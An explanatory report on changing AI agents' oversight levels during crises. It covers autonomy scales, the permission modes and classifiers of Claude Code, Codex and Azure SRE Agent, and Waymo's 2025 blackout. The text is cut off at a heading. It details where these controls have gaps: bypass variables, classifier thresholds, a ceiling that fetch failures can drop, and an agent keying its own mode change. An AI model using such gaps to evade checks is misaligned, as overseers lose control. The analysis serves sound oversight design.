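# Changing the oversight level of a running AI system: crises, authority, records and safety cases

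## What an oversight level is and what it means to change one at runtime

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that acts through other software: it reads files, runs commands and sends messages. Many agents have a setting that determines which of these actions need a person's approval, and someone can usually change it while the agent is running. Suppose an online shop's payment service fails on a Saturday night and an agent is repairing it. Before each step, such as reading a log, restarting a server or undoing last week's software release, the agent waits for the engineer on duty to approve. If the repair takes thirty steps and each approval takes two minutes, the approvals add an hour to the outage. A colleague proposes switching them off until the service is back.

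An AI system's *oversight level* is how much it may do before a person or an automated check must approve its actions or can intervene. Products tend to offer a few named settings, called *modes*, such as "review" or "autonomous". The *default* is the mode that applies when nobody has chosen one, and the *ceiling* is the loosest mode allowed for a given person or task. *Loosening* the level means checking fewer actions before they happen, and *tightening* it means checking more. Several parties can influence the level: the *provider*, which supplies the AI system; the *deployer*, which is the organisation that puts it to work; and the *user*, who works with it. Changing the level *at runtime* means changing it while the system is running, possibly in the middle of a task.

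Most researchers describe oversight in terms of autonomy, where high autonomy means loose oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement.

### Capability, permission and reversibility

Switching the approvals off would give the agent more permission without making it any better at repairing payment services. Discussions of autonomous AI often confuse permission with capability, so Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, built a corporate review procedure that keeps them apart. The procedure, described in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grades each agent on what it can technically do and on how much it may do unsupervised. They compare agents to staff, since an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need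 a signature first. Capability sets an upper limit on permission but does not otherwise determine it. In their worked example, a data-engineering agent scores high on capability and is deliberately given a lower grade for permission.

*Permission*, in the narrower sense used in computer security, is what the system is technically able to reach or alter, whether or not it has to ask first. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes two systems that show how independent permission and oversight can be. The "Supertool" has wide permissions and tight supervision. It can update database records and send formal notifications, but only when a human operator triggers the step. The "Autonomous Monitor" has hardly any supervision, and it continuously scans new legislation, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard without approval. Its permissions are narrow,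 however, because it has only read access to outside sources and cannot alter any official record.

Safin and Balta think that the two settings should move together. The less chance a person has to catch a mistake, the less the agent should be able to access. On that view, the engineer could drop the approvals and at the same time restrict the agent to the payment servers, an option the colleague did not mention.

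Reversibility is a separate matter because it is a property of the action. A deleted customer table may be unrecoverable no matter who approved the deletion. Safin and Balta trace reversibility to how the tool works and what a rollback requires in practice. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, which keeps the earlier version, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. They separate reversibility from the oversight level less than Safin and Balta do, and write it into the levels. At the third of their five levels, an agent may act without explicit approval only if it can return to the previous step or some other mitigation is in place. That seems a sensible rule for choosing a level, but loosening oversight during an outage does not make an irreversible command reversible.

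### The main scales

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated vehicles with arms and sensors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They thought a fully autonomous machine out of reach for such demanding work, and they wanted some of its benefits anyway, so they laid out ten ways of dividing a decision between person and computer. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint the condensed version that most later writers use:

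| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
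| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

The repair agent is at level 5, and the colleague is proposing to move it straight to level 7 or higher. People under pressure can easily overlook the level between them in the table. At level 6, the agent would announce that it will restart the server in thirty seconds, and would do so unless the engineer objected.

Johnson and colleagues criticize how people use this scale, and two of their criticisms matter for a setting that someone changes in a hurry. The first is that Sheridan and Verplank drew up their table for "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems doing many things at once. A thirty-step repair has no single level unless someone imposes one. The second is that the levels don't run neatly from less computer control to more. A computer that only supplies options may hold more of the power than one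 that picks between them, if it filters what it supplies and the person has no other way of knowing the options.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, partly answered the first complaint. They split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it) and let each have its own level of automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give the example of the American missile-defence system THAAD, which has relatively high automation for the first three functions and low automation for the last, so that a human controls the execution.

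Experimental evidence supports treating the functions differently. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated battlefield task in which Rovira and colleagues asked participants to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it, with help from a computer aid that was correct either 80 or 60 percent of the time. In some conditions the aid recommended or ranked engagements, and in another it only listed the possible pairings with distances and similar facts. Recommendations helped more than the list when they were right, but accuracy fell drastically when they were wrong, which did not happen with the list. This fall was more pronounced with the 80 percent aid, which fits the idea that people rely more on an aid that seldom fails.

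Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that in high-risk settings, designers can automate information functions heavily but should keep the automation of decision functions at a moderate level. In the outage, the agent could then read any log and draft any diagnosis without asking, but would still need approval for commands that change something. If twenty of the thirty steps only read logs, this would remove forty of the sixty minutes of waiting, and the engineer would still see every change before it happens.

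Feng and colleagues built their scale for AI agents in particular and named its five levels after the role that remains for the user:

- An *operator* plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
- A *consultant* gives direction and preferences while the agent leads, and can pause the agent but may have no way of taking over directly.
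- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a sign-off for a consequential action.
- An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues illustrate that the level is a design choice by imagining one agent with its user in each of the five roles. The model, tools and request stay the same, and the request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. A user acting as an approver confirms the report's format, while an observer just receives the report.

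Safin and Balta adopt these roles and note that removing a checkpoint, a pause fixed in advance at a certain step, moves the person at that step from approver towards observer, which is roughly what the colleague is proposing. But Safin and Balta's observer monitors and can intervene, while Feng and colleagues' observer has only the off-switch. The instruction "Switch the approvals off" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves open what the engineer can still do.

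### Checks before, during and after

The levels differ largely in when a person gets a chance to act. With approval, the agent can't take an action until someone agrees to it. This is the only level that can stop a bad command before it runs, and the one that makes customers wait. With monitoring, the agent goes ahead while someone watches and can interrupt. With review, someone reads the record afterwards, reverses what they can and perhaps tightens the setting for next time.

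Loosening oversight often moves a check later rather than removing it, so much depends on whether the later check works. Monitoring needs a person who is watching, actions slow enough to interrupt, and a way to interrupt them. Johnson and colleagues found that level 6 of the Sheridan–Verplank scheme lacks the last of these. Its fuller description has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which implies that the human is following along, but the functions behind the level include no stop. In the outage, the engineer could watch the agent's commands scroll past, but if ten of them run in ten seconds, the engineer is in effect quickly reviewing commands that have already run.

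Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which halts the work at a set step whatever the agent has produced, from an escalation, in which the agent itself stops and calls for a person because its inputs conflict or the situation is outside its remit. An agent may still escalate when its fixed approval checkpoints are removed, but how much protection that gives depends on how well the agent recognises its own limits. An automated check, such as a second model that reviews each proposed command, can also stand in for the person and answer much faster.

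### Levels that people change and levels that systems change

Researchers in robotics and software agents studied changes of level at runtime long before current AI products existed. They called the subject *adjustable autonomy*, meaning that a system varies its own autonomy as it runs, typically by handing a decision to a human in certain situations. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) addresses the case in which the human does not answer. Its test bed was Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that for more than six months rescheduled meetings, ordered lunches and found speakers for a research group at the University of Southern California. An assistant often could not determine whether its user would make a meeting. It could ask, but the user might be unreachable, and the other attendees would be kept waiting.

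Earlier designs committed an agent either to handing a decision over and waiting (H) or to deciding alone (A). Scerri and colleagues tried this rigid design in their own system, where it failed badly, and replaced it with planned sequences that included a third move, D, which changed the arrangements with everyone else to gain time. Under the sequence ADH, the agent first tried to decide alone. If it could not do so in time, it told the others that a meeting would start late, and if it still had no decision, it handed the matter to the user. The agent compared sequences by their expected value to the whole team, taking into account the harm from a wrong decision, from interrupting the user, from delay and from rearranging things. Users could overrule the calculation with safety constraints that forbade or required particular actions.

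The D move from the lunch-order case also works well for a payment outage, though the two situations are very different. The engineer and the colleague are arguing about H and A, but most of the pressure to choose between them goes away if the shop can switch to a backup payment processor for an hour, at some cost in fees.

Electric Elves is an example of *adaptive* automation because the system transfers control by itself. Automation is *adaptable* when a person makes the change. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable automation, since the pilot can adjust its level at any time. The colleague's proposal is also adaptable. In an adaptive version, the agent would drop its own approval requirements when, for example, the share of failed payments passed some threshold.

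Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the choice as a trade between unpredictability and workload. An adaptive system, which changes its own level, may surprise the people around it, while an adaptable system, which leaves the change to them, gives them another decision to make when they are already busy. They cite evidence for adaptive systems. Military air traffic controllers, for instance, showed lower workload when a decision aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it ran all the time. For adaptable systems they found preliminary evidence of benefits, but they doubted that anyone yet knew whether these would hold under high workload and stress, which are the conditions of the outage. Adaptive systems also have a weakness in those conditions, because a trigger tied to events can fire only for events that somebody foresaw.

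Changing the level is also a decision, and a designer can put it under oversight like any other. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that adaptive systems should at first either ask permission before they take on more, or announce the change and go ahead unless someone overrides it. These are levels 5 and 6 of the old scale, applied to changes of level. The recommendation has one exception, which lets a system start specific safety responses without asking in order to protect a crew. This exception is much narrower than a general loosening of oversight, because the designers have picked the responses beforehand.

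### Loosening on evidence and loosening under pressure

People loosen oversight either because an agent has built a good track record or because events put them under pressure. A deployer that has watched an agent restart servers correctly for six months may stop requiring approval for restarts, and may bring the requirement back if the record worsens. Zheng and colleagues have this gradual, reversible progression in mind. On the Saturday night, however, nobody has learned anything new about the agent, and only the consequences of waiting have changed. A good track record may make the colleague's proposal more reasonable, but it did not prompt the proposal, and the engineer might face the same one about an agent installed the day before. The rest of this report is about loosening under pressure.

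Here, a *crisis* is a situation in which time is short, delay does harm, and conditions differ from those in which anyone tested the system. A tight deadline is not a crisis if missing it does no harm. An emergency that the deployer has rehearsed with this agent at the looser oversight level is not a crisis either, because the conditions have been tested and evidence from the rehearsal still applies. Untested conditions make it particularly hard to set the oversight level, because the agent's past successes came under different conditions.

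Changing the oversight level at runtime also bears on what the deployer concluded before putting the agent to work. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Those conditions can include a *pre-approved range*, the set of oversight levels and circumstances that someone analysed and accepted before deployment. Feng and colleagues propose a related document, a certificate from an outside body that sets the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with a given set of tools in a given environment. A new tool or a changed environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to reapply, which is impossible during an outage.

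## How oversight settings work in current AI agents

The engineer's options for acting on the colleague's proposal depend on which agent the shop has installed. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and the developer can change the mode while they work. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent monitors services in Microsoft's cloud and responds to alarms, so somebody normally chooses its mode well before an alarm goes off. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The companies revise these settings often, so any description of them should include its date.

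### The modes of Claude Code

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed six modes. Some rely on a *classifier*, a second model that reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands (copy, move, delete) inside the project folder |
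| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the classifier approves; edits wait until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Everything, unless the classifier blocks it |
| Don't ask | Reading, plus actions that someone has approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no classifier |

The "don't ask" and "bypass permissions" modes both spare the user almost all prompts, but when an action would normally need approval, "don't ask" refuses it and "bypass permissions" runs it. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how much a mode allows. If the payment service failed while no user was present, "don't ask" would let the agent carry out only the repairs that someone had listed beforehand.

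Auto mode has become the usual starting point. In September, new sessions started in auto on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers started in Manual. By 24 November, Anthropic had made auto the default for interactive sessions on every plan for users with a recent version of the program. Automated runs still start in Manual, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. An engineer who has never changed the setting may therefore be working with most approvals off.

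Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. It may therefore reduce Safin and Balta's escalations, in which the agent itself calls for a person, at the same time as it reduces approvals.

### One command through the decision order

Suppose the agent is in auto mode and proposes to undo last week's release by deploying the previous version of the payment software to the servers that customers use. Claude Code runs a fixed series of tests on the command and stops at the first one that produces a decision.

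Claude Code starts by checking a command against rules that users and administrators have written. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, however specific each rule is. If a rule denies every command of a deployment tool, a narrower rule that allows rollbacks cannot make an exception. A deny rule blocks the command in every mode. An ask rule produces a prompt even in auto mode, and an allow rule normally lets the command run. When a session enters auto mode, however, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that covers all shell commands, because they would let almost everything skip auto mode's classifier.

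If no rule matches a command, Claude Code runs it without asking if the command only reads something or edits files in the project folder, except for a few protected files. A deployment does neither, so it goes to the classifier, which would probably block it because production deployments are on its default list of actions to block. The agent would then receive the reason for the block, and the engineer would get a notification and could approve the action by hand.

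Claude Code's own requests to the classifier contain the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, except simple look-ups. Anthropic leaves out the results of those commands so that hostile text in a file or on a web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier would assess the rollback without the error log that prompted it.

The engineer can also clear the block by writing to the agent, but must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. In Anthropic's example, "you can force-push" does not clear the block, because the engineer has not named the branch of code that the agent would overwrite. Each approval covers only one action unless the engineer makes it a standing approval.

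Engineers can also set restrictions in conversation, though these are less reliable. If an engineer has written "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier treats the sentence as a reason to block deployments. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and leaves that sentence out. Incidents tend to produce long conversations, so a deny rule is safer, and Anthropic recommends one for any restriction that must hold.

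The default list would cover much of a typical repair. Besides production deployments, it includes changes to shared infrastructure, turning a production feature on or off, changing the DNS records that direct traffic to a site, and removing machines from a cluster. The shop can configure exceptions in advance. Without them, switching from Manual to auto might save fewer approvals than the colleague expects, because Manual already lets read-only commands run and many of the remaining steps change production.

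### Back to prompts after three blocks

If the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Anthropic specified in its September documentation that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, while the total count continues through the session until it triggers a pause itself. Users cannot configure either threshold.

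In the outage, blocks on a deployment, a feature switch and a DNS change would together pause the agent and prompt the engineer, even though nobody had decided to tighten oversight. This is adaptive automation, because the system changes its own oversight level. But only blocks count towards the pause, so a harmful command that the classifier lets through has no effect on it. In an automated run with nobody to prompt, the agent does not pause, but skips the blocked action and carries on with whatever else it can do.

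Anthropic thinks repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. If so, the engineer will see blocks most often in a company that recently installed the agent and has not yet described its systems.

The bypass mode has no such fallback because it has no classifier. A user cannot enter it from a session that started without it enabled, so the engineer would have to relaunch the agent. Deny and ask rules still apply in this mode, and Claude Code still prompts before it deletes something like the user's entire home directory. By November that prompt had a two-minute countdown, after which the program denies the deletion. Users can remove this check with a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic tells users to use the mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host system, which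 rules out a live payment service.

### Who can change the mode in Claude Code

The user can change the mode at any time by pressing Shift+Tab, and switching to auto mode requires no confirmation. Many prompts for shell commands also include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so one answer can cover both the current step and most later ones. Asking the agent in conversation to change its mode has no effect, because the surrounding program, not the model, enforces the setting. The classifier's default list also covers an agent sending keystrokes to its own interface, which it could use to change its own mode.

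A project's settings file has less control over Claude Code than the user does. The file is stored with the code, so anyone who can change the code can usually change the file too. It can start sessions in Manual, for example, but Claude Code ignores it if it specifies auto or bypass. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies its allow rules only after the user has agreed to trust the folder. Ignoring "auto" in a project file has less effect since the default changed, because Claude Code then falls back on the built-in default, which is now usually auto.

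Administrators write *managed settings*, which override user and project settings as well as options typed at launch. They can choose the mode everyone starts in, though people can still switch to another. They can also disable auto or bypass mode altogether. If an administrator disables auto mode, sessions that are already running leave it and show a message that settings have disabled it. Before version 2.1.251, a running session kept auto mode until it ended.

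Changes to oversight settings do not always take effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, as of August 2026, Claude Code checks hourly for settings from a server and every thirty minutes for those from device-management software. It reloads a settings file on the machine as soon as the file changes. An administrator who wanted to tighten oversight of a running agent during an incident might therefore wait up to an hour, and would do better to tell the engineer to do it at the keyboard. Managed settings also have gaps. A developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the settings file, and the settings do not apply to other programs the developer uses.

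Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers. New sessions then start in Manual, and any session that has received the off setting keeps auto mode off until it ends. The shop's safety planning therefore has to allow for a change of oversight level that nobody at the shop made, although this one tightens oversight.

GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* describes a simpler control added to its coding assistant, Copilot, on 17 June 2026. Enterprise administrators can use it to stop Copilot's command-line tool and the VS Code editor from automatically skipping permission prompts, a setting often called "yolo mode".

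### Azure SRE Agent in an incident

Microsoft built Azure SRE Agent to handle incidents like the shop's. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, as of June 2026, gives the example of a 3:47 a.m. alarm about high memory use on a production service. The agent acknowledges the alarm and finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours with no recent deployment. It has a record of a restart fixing a similar problem, so it recommends restarting the service. In *Review* mode, it shows the evidence with buttons to approve or deny the restart. In *Autonomous* mode, it restarts the service immediately. In both modes, it checks after a restart whether memory use has fallen.

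By 14 June, Microsoft was specifying that the approval buttons in Review mode appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a service or changing its configuration. The agent can send emails, post to the chat program Teams and query outside data sources without approval, guided by its own reasoning and the instructions in its response plan. Some of those actions are harder to undo than a restart. For example, an email that wrongly tells customers their payments have failed will stay in their inboxes. Users who want control over such actions have to add it separately, through rules for individual tools or *hooks*, which are checks that run before or after a tool call.

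Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve actions. If the engineer on duty is a Standard User, the agent will wait for an administrator, however quickly the engineer responds.

Switching to Autonomous mode may not remove the wait, because the mode is separate from the agent's permissions. New agents can read Azure resources but not change them until someone grants more permissions. Even in Autonomous mode, an agent without the necessary permission requests temporary access through a person's credentials, and only an administrator can approve the request. At the shop, an Autonomous agent with only read access could find the fault in minutes but then have to wait for an administrator to wake up. The switch would help little unless the shop had granted the necessary permissions before the outage.

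Some limits apply in either mode. The agent never executes delete or remove commands, and sends people to the Azure website for those. It also cannot run commands on the service that stores passwords and keys. These limits deal directly with irreversible actions, so the mode governs steps that people can more often undo, although a bad configuration change can still do harm before anyone notices.

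### Azure's defaults in March, June and October 2026

Dated copies of Microsoft's documentation show that the meaning of the agent's settings changed during the year.

| | 12 March | 14 June | 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for incident response plans | Review | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Default for scheduled tasks | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Role of the agent's global mode | Ceiling | Fallback | Fallback, plus a limit on some new tasks |
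| Initial value of the global mode | Review | Review | Review |
| Recommended for production incidents | Review | Review | Review |

In March, Microsoft described the global mode as the maximum autonomy available to any trigger or task. If the global mode was Review, an incident plan could use only Review. But Microsoft also wrote in the same text that most teams left the global mode at Review and set selected triggers to Autonomous, which this limit would have prevented. It is therefore uncertain how strictly the product enforced the limit.

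In the June copy, Microsoft called the global mode a fallback, which applies when a plan or task has no mode of its own. The default for incident plans had also changed from Review to Autonomous. Going by the documentation, an agent would wait for approval under an incident plan created with the default level in March, but act without it under one created in June. Microsoft continued to recommend Review for production incidents. It also still advised teams to start with Review, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then loosen oversight only for triggers whose proposals the team always approves. The June default skips this observation period unless the team changes the level.

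By October, Microsoft's *Run Modes* had added a partial limit. A Standard User who creates a scheduled task through the programming interface cannot pick a looser mode than the global one, though an administrator can. The limit applies only when the user creates the task, and later runs keep whatever mode the task has. It does not cover incident plans, so a team that wants approvals during production incidents should set Review on each incident plan rather than rely on the global mode.

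### Codex's two settings

Codex separates permission from oversight more explicitly than the other two. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, describes a *sandbox mode*, which limits what commands can technically reach, and an *approval policy*, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. The sandbox can be read-only, allow changes within the project folder, or be turned off. OpenAI lists three common approval policies. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks only before going beyond the sandbox, and under "never", it does not ask.

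The effect of the "never" approval setting depends heavily on the sandbox. With a read-only sandbox, the agent can read but not change anything. With no sandbox, it has what OpenAI labels dangerous full access. The shop could choose a setup between these, with approvals off and network access limited to the payment servers. That would follow Safin and Balta's advice, but it would take some preparation because Codex's default sandbox has no network access.

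Under the "on-request" policy, the user answers the agent's requests by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that lets the user have a second agent answer them instead. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same. OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because the main one is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

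The reviewer resembles Claude Code's classifier, but two differences would matter in the outage. It assesses only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so its usefulness depends on where someone drew that boundary. It also receives relevant command results, so it could take the error log into account when assessing the rollback, but hostile text in a log could also reach it.

Codex responds to repeated denials more abruptly than Claude Code does. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews within one turn of work, it aborts the turn with a warning. The user can override a single denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again. Claude Code's fallback lets the repair continue if the engineer is there to answer. After Codex aborts, the engineer has to start the agent again, which takes time but may also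 prompt a look at what went wrong.

By September, the ChatGPT desktop app offered these combinations as named modes. The Chinese edition of the documentation, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), labels them in English as "Ask for approval", "Auto-review" and "Full access". The last two appear in the menu only after a user enables them in the app's settings. Enabling them does not select them or change existing chats.

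### Where the designs differ

When people under pressure deliberately move away from the default, only the ceiling limits them. Administrators can easily set a default when they need a ceiling. In Claude Code, for example, auto mode remains available when administrators set a managed starting mode. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* similarly distinguishes *managed defaults*, which users can change during a session, from *requirements*, which they cannot override.

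Ceilings also differ in whether they cover modes added later. The administrator switches in Claude Code and Copilot block specific named modes, so they might not block a new, looser one. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* described a stricter method for Codex's access profiles, which were then in beta. The administrator lists the profiles that users may select, and Codex denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds later.

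The scope of a change matters as much as its size. In Claude Code, a mode covers the session, so an engineer who loosens it to restart one server also loosens it for whatever they ask next. Azure SRE Agent attaches the mode to a response plan or task, so the shop could let the agent restart the payment service on its own and still review everything else. But the looser mode would also apply to every later incident that the plan covers. Both coding agents also offer one-time approval of a named action, which is narrower than either mode.

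Products also vary in whether a tightened policy applies to work already in progress. Claude Code sessions leave auto mode when the administrator disables it. Codex reapplies managed defaults only at its next launch, and OpenAI tells administrators who distribute settings through Apple's device management to ask users to restart. According to the October documentation for Azure SRE Agent, lowering the global mode does not change scheduled tasks that already have a looser mode of their own. An administrator who wanted to tighten everything during an incident would also have to find and edit each of those tasks.

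An automated check can itself fail, and is likely to do so during an outage. As Anthropic described in November, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's servers return no verdict on it, and can stop the turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict. Codex does not run an action if its review times out or produces an unreadable answer, but it tells the main agent that a timeout does not prove the action is dangerous. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the company's agent, CoCo, shows the normal approval prompt when its classifier fails or times out. All three designs avoid running the action unchecked. CoCo's suits an outage with an engineer at the keyboard, because the repair can continue at the speed of manual approval. With Claude Code, the engineer would have to switch to Manual to get the same result.

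The administrator's ceiling can fail too, and Codex is more permissive when it does. As of June 2026, business customers could store their requirements with OpenAI, and Codex fetched them when it started. If the fetch failed and the computer had no valid saved copy, Codex continued without those requirements. A network fault during a crisis could therefore remove the ceiling when people most wanted to exceed it. An administrator can guard against this by also putting the requirements in a file on each machine, which Codex reads separately.

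## The case for loosening oversight in a crisis, and the case against

The colleague who wants to switch off the approvals during the payment outage needs four premises:

- Delay does harm.
- Waiting for human approval causes much of the delay.
- The agent acts acceptably without approval.
- No safer way to save the time exists.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. The engineer can check the first two by watching the failed payments mount up and timing the approvals. Whether the agent would act acceptably without approval is harder to tell, because that depends on commands it has not yet proposed. Looking for a safer way takes time that nobody feels they have. People under pressure may therefore have good evidence for only half of the argument but feel that they have it for the whole.

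### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may cross, and waits for the answer. In the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer Jack Stoddard said the company had introduced these confirmations early in its deployment, as a precaution, and had biased the cars towards requesting them. The approach had worked in smaller outages.

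On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the same commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were dark from noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

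Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among its 829 cars, so some cars must have stopped repeatedly. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported these stops as over 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves about 63 for manual retrieval, which matches SFCTA's count of at least 63. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation.

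Delay did harm here, much of it because of where the cars waited. A car stopped in an intersection blocks everyone behind it, unlike a coding agent waiting for approval. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs at a lower level on the industry's automation scale if it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. Waiting was not a safe fallback in this case, though designers who add an approval step often treat it as one.

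Faster approval would not have prevented all of the harm, however. Deputy fire chief Pat Rabbitt told a city hearing that a Waymo had encroached on an emergency scene inside an area that cars were supposed to avoid (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it. Cars that move more readily could encroach on emergency scenes more often.

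The timing supports the premise that human approval was the bottleneck, since the cars handled the blackout until their requests came in faster than people could answer them. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

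It is less clear how much of the gridlock the confirmations caused. Waymo's count of stops includes cars held up by ordinary congestion and other people's erratic driving, and the company says only some of its cars waited for an answer at dark traffic signals.

### Whether the cars could do without the check

Within days, Waymo announced updates that would tell its cars about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". By the end of January 2026 it could mark a whole region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. In March, Wang reported, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Waymo loosened oversight for one type of decision under one condition, and did so after the crisis, when it had time to examine what had happened.

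The 7,000 crossings don't show that the check was unnecessary. The total includes both crossings that cars made alone and crossings that a remote worker confirmed, and Waymo gave no breakdown in its blog post or its filing. If the cars requested confirmation mainly when they were less certain, a good record at the intersections they crossed alone is weak evidence of how they would have handled the others without it.

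It would be more useful to know how often the remote workers told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If they almost never did, the check did little that evening but delay traffic, whereas a rate of one car in fifty would mean the update removed a real protection. Even if the workers almost always agreed with the car, some doubt would remain, because reviewers who approve nearly everything may be missing errors.

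Waymo's overall safety record doesn't settle the matter either, because its cars presumably did nearly all of their driving with the traffic lights working. The Voice of San Francisco reported that, at the March hearing, the company's Michael Magee cited an 88 percent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers.

Two later problems, neither involving the blackout updates, show why a software correction needs evidence of its own. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, because some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records. The regulator is now investigating whether Waymo's software update failed to stop cars from passing school buses, according to Claims Journal's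 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

The other problem bears more directly on blackouts. Claims Journal also reported a recall that followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the update on 6 November 2026. Police had to direct traffic during the December blackout, so a car that crosses dark intersections without human confirmation will sometimes meet an officer in the middle of one. The third premise therefore requires more than the ability to handle a four-way stop.

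California has meanwhile tightened oversight on freeways. From 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars there, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the incidents behind the order. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and the next day a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The DMV's reasons concerned freeways and construction zones, not dark signals.

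In effect, the DMV restricted one task and left driving on city streets unchanged. It acted after earlier restrictions and corrective actions in May had failed to prevent a recurrence, although Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incidents. It will lift the order when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. The burden of proof therefore falls on the party that wants looser oversight, which is much harder to insist on during an emergency, such as when an ambulance is waiting at an intersection.

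### Other ways to save the time

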